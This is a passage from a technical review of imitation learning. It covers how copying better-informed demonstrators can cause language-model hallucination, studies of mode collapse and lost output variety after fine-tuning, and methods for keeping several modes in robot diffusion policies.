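Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar five-choice problem for 2,000 steps. Under some settings, the copying method repeated its first, random choice indefinitely, so it was right in only one run in five. It worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. This may be because, as in the slot-machine example, a less reliable expert's choices give less information about the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues avoided the problem with on-policy training, in which the learner chooses its own actions and learns from the situations they produce. This worked wherever the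 feedback carried any information about the right choice.

The same thing might happen in a language model. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine asking a model who wrote a research paper. The model is uncertain and happens to produce "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model writes the rest of the answer as if Maxwell's authorship were established. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals most of what the demonstrator knew, and large when the conversation is ambiguous. Neither paper measures how often the effect occurs in language models, though Douglas and colleagues test it in small networks playing simple games.

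Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem when the demonstrators vary in skill and the model is asked to play like a winner. In their three-card game, players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win twice as often after an opening heart as after an opening diamond, so a model trained on their games and conditioned on winning opens with a heart two times in three. This caution is unnecessary, because the model would follow an opening diamond with two more and win. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own games leads it toward the best strategy, because the training games then reflect the model's own knowledge and play.

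### Does copying better-informed writers teach made-up facts?

Mixing may explain some hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model copying someone who knows more than it does is in effect guessing the missing information and then acting as if it had observed it. Suppose the writers always know who wrote a paper and simply state the name, while the model assigns equal probability to ten names. The model minimizes log loss by stating each name one time in ten, without qualification, so it is wrong nine times out of ten. It gives no probability to "I don't know" because no writer needed to say it.

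OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported. He said that if a model has never come across the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that training on a known answer teaches the model to use its knowledge, while training on an unknown one teaches it either an isolated fact or, if it generalises, to make things up. The annotator can't tell which answers the model knows because nobody has a list of its knowledge. Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, which can penalise a wrong guess.

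A reader of Goldberg's post objected that Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuned models made things up less often than the base models, and less often than models that were then trained with reinforcement learning. But that comparison used tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument concerns questions that a model answers from memory. The comparison was also between fine-tuning and no fine-tuning, so it couldn't show whether fine-tuning on unknown facts is worse than fine-tuning on known ones.

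In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate questions peaked, but they did a lot if it continued. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of well-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98%.

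That is strong evidence that unknown facts can do damage, but it doesn't establish that the model learned to guess. Learning new facts might instead have corrupted old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the two explanations by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model had as much unknown material to learn either way. After a million facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen 39 points from its peak when the invented names were realistic, but at most 4 points when they were random identifiers. At 10,000 facts, partly realistic names did an intermediate amount of damage.

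Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the model. They also reduced forgetting by penalising the model for drifting from the outputs of a copy saved early in training. In their experiments on real facts, this cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

This is good evidence for forgetting, but it leaves much of Gao's argument unrefuted. The study counts errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, whereas Gao and Schulman were concerned with questions it never could answer. A habit of guessing learned on random identifiers also might not carry over to ordinary city names.

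Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing the habit itself. They took answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, broke them into individual claims, and checked which factual claims the base model Qwen3 4B could recall. It could recall about 79% of them, so roughly a fifth of what the writers stated as fact was beyond it. The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same number of answers and the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of known facts in the answers. They asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people:

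| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Only the model trained entirely on known facts refused often, although all three had seen the same number of refusals. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model when to answer. In the 100% set, the training examples gave answers when the model could recall the facts and refusals when it couldn't, but this pattern didn't hold in the other two sets. The model trained on the 100% set was more accurate but made far fewer correct claims in total. The damage did not grow steadily with the share of unknown facts, as going from half to all made almost no difference. The test covers one base model and one data set, and the answers with more known facts were also somewhat longer.

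Another result from Becker and colleagues suggests that better-informed writers are only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the writers' factual answers with the base model's own, the share of correct claims in the biographies fell from 36.0% to 34.0%. The base model also makes things up, so fine-tuning on its answers trains the model on those inventions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents a theorem that makes this unsurprising. A well-calibrated base model, whose probabilities match how often things are true, will still make up arbitrary facts at a rate at least as high as the share of such facts missing from its training data.

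So better-informed writers are one cause among several, and the best evidence that they matter concerns when a model answers rather than what it knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites similar evidence from earlier work that when a fine-tuned model doesn't know an answer, it imitates the answers it saw to unfamiliar questions in training. If those were confident names and dates, it will produce more of them. Writers could say "I don't know" instead, but they would have to base this on the model's knowledge rather than their own, and base models differ in what they know.

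## Mode collapse in fine-tuned language models

A model that reproduced its writers' answers in proportion to how often they gave them would tell six in ten users to start the business and four in ten to stay put. Many fine-tuned models instead give almost everyone the same answer. Whether that is mode collapse depends on what you compare the model with.

Suppose a base model, trained on advice from across the web, answers the question in 50 different ways, while the ten writers use only two of them, a firm yes and a firm no. A fine-tuned model that matches the writers' split, saying yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, has lost 48 of the base model's answers but has copied the writers accurately. If it says yes every time, it has collapsed relative to both the base model and the writers.

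A researcher can compare a tuned model with its base model just by sampling both many times on the same prompts. Comparing the tuned model with the pool of demonstrators requires several people's answers to each prompt, and an ordinary SFT dataset has only one. Most studies therefore use the base model as the reference, and much of the collapse they report could be the tuned model faithfully copying demonstrators whose answers vary little.

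### Low temperature

A model can learn the right proportions and still hide them when it is sampled at a low temperature. The writers' 60 to 40 split changes as follows:

| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

This is a collapse relative to the pool, but it is easy to undo because the model still assigns probability to the other answer and will produce it again when sampled at $T=1$.

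Lowering the temperature doesn't always favor the majority answer, because language models apply temperature to each token, which puts an answer that people phrase in several ways at a disadvantage. Suppose six of ten demonstrators answer yes and four answer no. The noes all open with the same word, while the yeses are split evenly between three different openings. Each opening for yes then has a probability of 20%, against 40% for no. At $T=0.5$ the model outputs no 57% of the time, and at $T=0.1$ almost always.

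Developers often accept this loss of variety because a low temperature can improve a single answer. But tuned models often give less varied answers even at a temperature of 1, so training must cause some of the loss.

### Tuned models against their base models

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models with their official instruction-tuned versions. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time".

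A separate language model then gave every story a one-word label for each of eight attributes: summary, main character's name, location, genre, narrative structure, cultural context, type of world and imagery. For each attribute, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels across a model's stories, then averaged the eight results to get what they call semantic entropy. It is high if the stories have many different settings and names for the main character, and changes in wording alone don't affect it.

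Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied stories, so the gap widened with size. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm ideas first, or to write several different stories in one go, narrowed the gap but did not close it. With the second method, variety in the Llama models stayed roughly constant with size instead of falling.

This comparison can't show which part of the tuning caused the collapse, because the released models had preference training as well as SFT. The researchers got cleaner evidence from three small models that they pretrained from scratch and then trained for one pass through Tülu 3, a public SFT collection, with no preference training. The table gives the semantic entropy of these models' stories, and its last row shows a remedy described later.

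| | 0.6B parameters | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

SFT alone clearly reduces variety, but it is less clear that SFT explains why larger tuned models are less varied. According to the paper, the loss of variety worsens with scale, but here it was 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68, and the three tuned models were about equally varied. Preference training may cause part of the decline in the released models, or a range of 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters may be too small to show the trend.

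Springer and colleagues also found that the better a model fitted the SFT data, the less varied its stories were. Training on more examples reduced variety further. This suggests that the models were successfully learning a narrow distribution, since more data should have made the stories more varied if the models had been failing to learn the data's full range.

### Narrow data

A further experiment by Springer and colleagues supports that reading. They took subsets of about 200,000 stories from a synthetic collection in which every story has a labelled topic, and varied only the number of topics in each subset (5, 14 or 48, in equal shares). They did the same with the stories' personas. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied subsets wrote more varied stories. The models trained on few topics wrote a narrower range of stories than the base model, but that range reflected their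 training data, as expected when training minimizes log loss.

The training data also seem to affect when variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The Think version learned from long reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. At each stage, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

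| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Having only two teachers may well have given the Think version less variety to copy. But comparing it with the Instruct version can't isolate that effect, because the Instruct version began its SFT from the Think model and its data also differed in format and content. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, so the figures measure variety at that setting rather than everything the models had learned.

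Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum, most of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

### Many passes over one answer

Even a varied pool of demonstrators can produce a model whose answers vary little, if each prompt has one answer and training goes over it many times. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstrator wrote the third. One step of training on log loss changes the tokens' raw scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The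 score of every other token falls, even if that token would have been just as good. Each further pass does the same, and the changes stop only when the demonstrated token has a probability of 1.

Conflicting answers to the same prompt would prevent this, because training on the noes would counteract training on the yeses until the model matched the pool's 60 to 40 split. When a prompt has only one answer, the data contains no conflicting example to counteract it.

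If each of the ten writers answers a different one of ten similar prompts, and the model memorises all ten answers, it still outputs yes six times and no four times across the prompts, so a quick check would find nothing wrong. But a user who repeats any one of these prompts always gets the same reply.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, detect this by measuring the collision probability, which is how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. It is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ for the ten writers and 1 for the model that memorised its answers. They also show that random fitting error raises the collision probability on average. Training on small samples therefore tends to make a model's answers less varied, even if its errors cancel out across prompts, though starting from a base model with very spread-out answers can outweigh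 this effect.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model for 5,000 steps on mathematics problems with one reference solution each. Its loss on the training problems fell from 1.85 to 0.04. Its loss on separate problems fell to a low of 0.44 at step 1,000 and then rose to 0.98, a sign of memorisation. The entropy of the model's final answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85.

Part of that fall is desirable, because a math problem has one right answer and the model's accuracy on a single try rose from 48.1% to 62.4%. But its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 tries rose only from 62.0% to 66.0%. Two other methods reached about 74% on that measure with similar single-try accuracy, so ordinary SFT probably eliminated some useful approaches.

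### Preference training

After SFT, many developers train the model to produce answers that people or other models prefer. This can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. In the standard theory, which Skobelev and colleagues summarise, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $r$ is a score that reflects people's preferences, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

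Suppose the model initially says yes 60% of the time, and raters shown a yes and a no prefer the yes 60% of the time. The usual way of turning preferences into scores puts yes ahead by $\log 1.5$. With $\lambda=1$, the fine-tuned model says yes 69% of the time, the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, it says yes 99% of the time. Unlike lowering the temperature, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so sampling at $T=1$ no longer recovers the 40% who said no.

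This calculation describes the ideal result of training, which real models don't always match. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the Instruct model lost a good deal of variety at this stage, while the Think model had little left by then. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured variety in an older model, OLMo-2-7B, by how improbable each of its answers was under another language model that had been given the rest. Variety fell with SFT, again with preference training, and again with reinforcement learning.

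*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold, and by that measure every kind of post-training increased variety. Base models produce so much unusable text that a tuned model can offer more good alternatives even though its overall range is narrower. This measure may be the better one for a user who wants five workable story ideas, but it gives little evidence about whether the model still represents everyone who wrote its data.

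### Anchoring the choice of subject

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of stories teaches a model how to write a good story and also which stories to write. Springer and colleagues try to keep the first lesson and discard the second. They treat an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the result of two choices: what to write about, $z$, and how to write it. The distribution of answers in the SFT data is then

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z R^*(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z)$$

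where $R^*$ is how often the SFT data choose each subject and $Q^*$ is how they write about it. Ordinary SFT learns both. Annotation-anchored training aims instead for

$$P_R^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z)$$

in which $R$, the choice of subject, comes from the pretraining text. The method has three steps:

1. Before pretraining, another language model labels each chunk of text with short tags for things like its topic, location and the people in it. The tags go in front of the chunk, so the new model learns to predict tags as well as text.
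2. For SFT, the tags that describe each demonstrated answer go between the prompt and the answer. The loss covers only the answer, so the model learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning which tags the SFT data favour. (In 0.3% of examples the loss also covers the tags' format, which keeps the layout stable.)
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first generates its own tags and then an answer to match. The user sees only the answer.

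In one of the paper's examples, the model trained with ordinary SFT begins a story about a girl named Alice whose heart is as vast as the ocean. The anchored model first produces a tag for Baghdad, then writes about a woman named Amira.

For the largest model, ordinary SFT cut semantic entropy from 8.56 to 6.88. The anchored model scored 8.30, closing roughly 85% of that gap. This was the best result of the three sizes; the method closed 73% of the gap at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion. The largest anchored and ordinary models had almost the same average accuracy on a set of standard tests, at 62.3% and 62.4%.

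Tagged pretraining and tags at generation time both contribute to the higher entropy. When the researchers applied the later steps to the 1B model that had been pretrained without tags, entropy was 7.06 instead of 7.67. When the 2.5B anchored model answered without generating tags first, its entropy fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to ordinary SFT. A developer therefore can't expect the full benefit from adding the method to an existing base model pretrained without tags.

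The method preserves the base model's variety, which can make the model copy the pool of writers less faithfully. If the tags recorded whether a piece of advice was encouraging or discouraging, the model's advice would be encouraging about as often as advice in its pretraining text, regardless of how often the ten writers were encouraging. Matching the pretraining text seems fine for the setting of a story, but it is harder to defend if a developer hired the writers for their judgement.

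### Losses that preserve entropy

Other methods leave pretraining alone and change the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' method, GEM, alters the loss so that a demonstrated token takes probability mainly from its likeliest rivals and leaves unlikely tokens largely untouched. A setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls how far it does this, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \bar p(a\mid s)^{\beta}$$

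where $\bar p$ is the pool's distribution. At the paper's setting of $\beta=0.7$, a pool that splits 60 to 40 gives a model that splits 57 to 43. So with unlimited data GEM would make a model slightly more varied than its pool.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary log loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. An ideal GEM model sampled at a temperature of 0.7 would therefore restore the 60 to 40 split, and an ideal log-loss model sampled at about 1.43 would match the GEM model sampled at 1. In practice, fine-tuning stops well short of the ideal, so the two methods produce models that differ by more than a change of temperature.

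When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GEM, the entropy of its outputs was 0.76, compared with 0.42 with log loss. On a set of programming problems, both models solved about a third in one try. With 100 tries, the GEM model solved 82.5% and the log-loss model 75.5%, so the extra variety included correct programs that the log-loss model rarely produced.

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared several losses on larger models, including three that had only been pretrained. Ordinary SFT at least roughly doubled the overlap in wording between a model's stories, although a language model judge rated the stories as better. Their own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with extra weight on demonstrated tokens that the model finds unlikely. It brought the overlap in stories back to about the base models' level with little loss of quality, but on short instructions it recovered only part of the variety.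 A rival loss produced the most varied stories, but their quality fell below the base model's for all three of the models that had only been pretrained.

Khan and colleagues keep log loss but change the answers the model trains on. Their method, trajectory-mixed supervision, runs ordinary SFT once and saves ten copies of the model along the way. Each copy answers every training prompt. A fresh model then trains on a mixture that gives the original reference answer a weight of 0.25 and the saved copies' answers 0.75. On the mathematics problems, this raised the entropy of final answers from 0.85 to 1.28 and the success rate over 100 tries from 66.0% to 74.0%. Most of the targets now come from the model's own earlier attempts, so the added variety comes from the model rather than the demonstrators.

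Developers may want variety because they plan further training. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) rewards entropy only at tokens where several continuations are reasonable. After reinforcement learning, its two models averaged 2.06 and 1.20 points higher across eight mathematics tests than models that began with ordinary SFT. None of these methods measures the spread of opinion in the pool of demonstrators, so developers can't tell from them whether they have restored the right amount of variety.

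### Comparisons with people

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 chat models on 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many ways, such as requests for a riddle or for the best car to buy. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A classifier then grouped answers if a reader who had seen one would get no further use from another, such as two stories with the same plot and different names. The classifier agreed with human judgements 79% of the time.

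GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. The largest Llama model was an exception, with more varied answers than the 70-billion-parameter one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of the three leading models in the comparison. When each model was shown its previous answers and had to give a different one, its answers were about as varied as those of the eight people. The models could still produce the alternatives, but rarely did under ordinary sampling.

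*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports a similar result. Chains of people and chains of AI models wrote and revised stories, with a different person or a fresh copy of the model at each stage. Raters found the human stories less creative than the AI stories, but the human stories were much more varied. The human stories became more alike as other people revised them, so editing can reduce the variety of human writing before any model trains on it.

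Neither study compares a model with the people who wrote its training data. Eight colleagues at one university might be more or less varied than the contractors who wrote training data for GPT-4o, and no one outside OpenAI could check.

Skobelev and colleagues do make that comparison, using survey answers and computer programs. They fine-tuned four models with up to 4 billion parameters on individual responses to three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a respondent's demographic group, and the model chose one of the listed answers. They then divided the model's collision probability by that of real respondents in the same group. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people.

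Before this fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on small data sets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. One model's ratio on the US General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before falling back toward 1. The models' distribution of answers also moved closer to the respondents', so the models improved in which opinions they gave as well as in how much those opinions varied.

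Across the full set of coding contest problems, two models initially wrote programs that varied less than those people had submitted, and two wrote programs that varied more. Fine-tuning brought all four closer to the human level of variety. The researchers compared the structure of the programs here because two people almost never write identical code.

This is good evidence that SFT has no built-in tendency to collapse relative to its pool. It also fits Springer and colleagues' finding that more data made models narrower, because in both cases the model moved toward its training data. One set of data was varied and the other was not. Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. If $C(p)$ is the pool's collision probability and $C(q)$ the model's, then

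$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the log loss that training can remove. As the divergence approaches zero, the model's variety must approach the pool's. The bound is of little use for long answers, because small errors at each token add up and soon push it above 1, the largest difference possible.

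Survey questions and contest problems also have answers from many people, which most SFT prompts lack. No published study appears to have compared a tuned model's written answers with several answers to the same prompts from the annotators who trained it, so the claim that chat models have collapsed relative to those annotators remains untested. Robot researchers can test the equivalent claim more easily because they can record many people doing the same task from the same starting point, and they have found that some diffusion policies do collapse.

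## Mode collapse when the demonstrations are balanced: evidence from robot control

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action is left. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the method on 15 robot tasks in *Diffusion Policy*. They expected it to cope with demonstrators who act differently in the same situation, because different starting noise can lead to different actions.

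To train the network, engineers take a demonstrated action $a$ and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to it:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the action remains, from nearly all of it to almost none. The network takes the noisy action, the noise level and the situation as input, and learns to predict the added noise under a squared-error loss. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean action. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and moves toward a clean action in many small steps, predicting the noise again at each step. It usually produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, rather than a single one.

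Squared-error loss still makes the network predict an average, but only over the actions that could plausibly have produced the noisy value it sees. Of the ten drivers, six are at −1 and four are at +1. Suppose the noisy value is 0.5. If $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the value is nearly all noise, and the best estimate of the clean action is −0.15, close to the pool's mean of −0.2. If $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the value almost certainly came from a driver who went right, and the best estimate is +1. A perfect denoiser's estimates therefore start near the average and move toward −1 or +1 as the noise decreases. If sampling adds no further randomness, starting values below about 0.25 end at −1 and the rest end at +1. Since 60% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.25, the policy chooses the two actions in the same proportions as the drivers.

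In Push-T, the robot can go round the T-shaped block on either side. Chi and colleagues reported that their policy was equally likely to take either side, while a mixture of Gaussians favoured one. They based this on a plot of paths sampled from one position. Pan and colleagues plotted a flow policy from a similar position, and it kept to one side. However, neither team controlled how often the demonstrations went each way.

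### Ten policies trained on mirrored demonstrations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled the balance of the demonstrations in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*. They started the T-shaped block half a turn from its target orientation, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. Half of every training batch was the mirror image of the other half, so the network trained on exactly as many clockwise as counterclockwise examples. They trained ten policies from different random seeds and ran each one 50 times from the same start.

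On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction. Eight of the ten policies never went the other way, and the other two did so in 12 runs out of 100. This is mode collapse relative to the balanced demonstrations. The preferred direction differed between policies, so the task itself did not favour one. The policies still covered about 95% of the target area with the block, so an engineer who checked only performance would not have noticed the collapse.

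Next, the researchers replaced the trained network with a denoiser computed directly from the demonstrations. For a finite set of recorded chunks $a_i$, the best possible estimate of the clean action has a formula:

$$\hat a(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

With the same sampling procedure, this denoiser turned the block each way about equally often. From 256 samples of starting noise, it produced actions that matched 174 different recorded chunks. Given the same samples, the ten trained networks matched an average of 2.6 chunks each, and three matched only one. The data and the sampling procedure could therefore support both modes, so the mode collapse came from what the networks had learned.

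Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the random pairing of noise with actions during training. Because the pairing is random and robot actions have few dimensions, noisy versions of clockwise and counterclockwise pushes overlap over a wide range of noise levels. Where they overlap, the best prediction is close to the average of the two. This is harmless if the network learns to separate them as the noise falls, but to do so, its prediction must change steeply over a small range of inputs. If it learns too gradual a change, a small asymmetry from randomness in training can make nearly every sample push in the same direction.

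To check this, they moved the noisy input along the line between the two modes and measured how far the predicted action moved. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the computed denoiser's prediction moved 4.29 units and the trained networks' moved only 0.24. Any collapsed network would probably respond weakly to noise, though, so this measurement doesn't establish that random pairing caused the collapse, and changing the pairing is a better test.

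### Matching noise to actions

The researchers kept the same noise samples but changed which action received which. For a batch of $B$ actions, rescaled to $\tilde a_i$, they chose the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total distance:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_\pi\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert\tilde a_i-\varepsilon_{\pi(i)}\rVert$$

With the ten drivers, actions of −1 would mostly receive negative noise and actions of +1 positive noise, so their noisy versions would overlap much less. The method needs no labels for the modes and doesn't change how the policy samples its actions.

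In Push-T, the predicted action now moved 1.93 units instead of 0.24, and the rarer direction became much more common. The table also covers two simulated tasks in which a two-armed robot can start with either arm.

| Task | Rarer mode, random pairing | Rarer mode, matched pairing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 14.6 times |
| Stack blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 6.0 times |
| Place bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 7.5 times |

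Performance on these three tasks barely changed. This is good evidence that pairing matters, but the matched policies still fall short of the 50% that mixing would give. The Push-T results also varied widely between training runs. The average's standard error of 7.6 points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 24 points, so some individual policies were probably still quite lopsided.

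On two tasks with four modes each, ordinary training lost one mode completely. On the first, placing a shoe, the other three modes remained fairly common on average, a much milder collapse than in Push-T. Matching brought back the missing mode on both tasks, but the policies performed it less reliably. On the second task, rotating an object with a QR code, the recovered mode succeeded only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 87% to 73%. On a real humanoid robot, matching changed the policies from always using one hand to using each hand half the time on both tasks tested, while success fell from 75% to 60% on one and from 100% to 90% on the other. Each of these had only one training run.

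The results also depend on when matching begins. In Push-T, ordinary training gradually concentrated the policy on one direction. Matching from the start gave good balance but less accurate pushing. Starting at epoch 50 left 65% of runs in the dominant direction, and starting at epoch 100 left 77%.

Other diffusion policies have kept more than one mode without this remedy. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, report that a standard diffusion policy could turn both left and right at the same intersection in a driving simulator, though it drove less consistently on routes with several intersections. Their evidence for distinct routes comes from selected runs, so it does not show how often the policy took each one.

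### What a policy needs to keep several modes

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, derive mathematical conditions for two kinds of policy to keep their modes.

Some policies use a latent variable, a code $z$ that stands for whatever the situation leaves open. During training, an encoder compresses the demonstrated action into $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the action from $z$ and the situation. When the robot acts alone there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the policy draws $z$ at random from a prior distribution. To keep the codes close to that prior, training adds a penalty with weight $\beta$:

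$$L=L_{\text{rebuild}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,s)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\big)$$

If the decoder is to rebuild the right mode $M$ every time, the code has to identify it. The information $I$ that the code carries about the action, beyond what the situation gives, must therefore be at least the entropy of the modes:

$$I(A;Z\mid S)\ \ge\ H(M\mid S)$$

The right-hand side is $\log K$ for $K$ equally common modes and 0.67 for the ten drivers. If we allow the decoder to get the mode wrong with probability $\rho$, the requirement falls by $H_b(\rho)+\rho\log(K-1)$, where $H_b(\rho)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\rho$.

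The penalty also puts a ceiling on this information. A policy that ignores the code has no penalty and some total loss $C$. The best policy's loss can't be higher, so its penalty is at most $C/\beta$, and the penalty is never smaller than the information in the code. Hence

$$I(A;Z\mid S)\ \le\ C/\beta$$

A $\beta$ above $C/\log K$ therefore makes it impossible to recover $K$ equally common modes without error. In a simulated navigation task with two routes, success was 96.5% at $\beta=0.01$, 17% at 0.31 and zero at 0.62. The theoretical limit, allowing 10% errors, was 1.25, so training lost the modes at values of $\beta$ well below the limit. Datres and colleagues expect ACT, an earlier policy of this kind, to produce a single mode at its default $\beta$ of 10, although the limit depends on the task and the scale of the loss.

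Diffusion and flow policies have no separate code. If all the randomness is in the starting noise, the policy is a function from noise to actions. Suppose that moving the noise by some distance never moves the action by more than $L$ times that distance, and that the modes are at least $\Delta$ apart. Noise values that lead to different modes must then be at least $\Delta/L$ apart. Noise in the gaps leads to actions outside every mode. The number of modes that each have a probability above $\tau$ is limited by

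$$N_\tau\le 1+\left\lfloor\frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|+1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta}\right\rfloor$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard bell curve. A smooth function, with a small $L$, can't give substantial probability to many widely separated modes. A related result concerns $B$, the probability of an action outside all the modes:

$$L\,B\ \ge\ (N_\tau-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

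Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For the drivers, $\Delta=2$. If the policy gives each side a probability above 35%, then $B$ is at least $0.37/L$. With $L=10$, at least 3.7% of approaches end up on neither side, and only a steeper function can lower this minimum.

The experiments fit this trade-off. On tasks with two and four routes, flow policies changed steeply between modes and almost always succeeded. With 16 routes, they changed less steeply relative to the distance between routes, and about half of the noise values on straight lines between modes gave invalid paths. The policies still produced nearly all 16 routes, but fewer than half of the runs succeeded.

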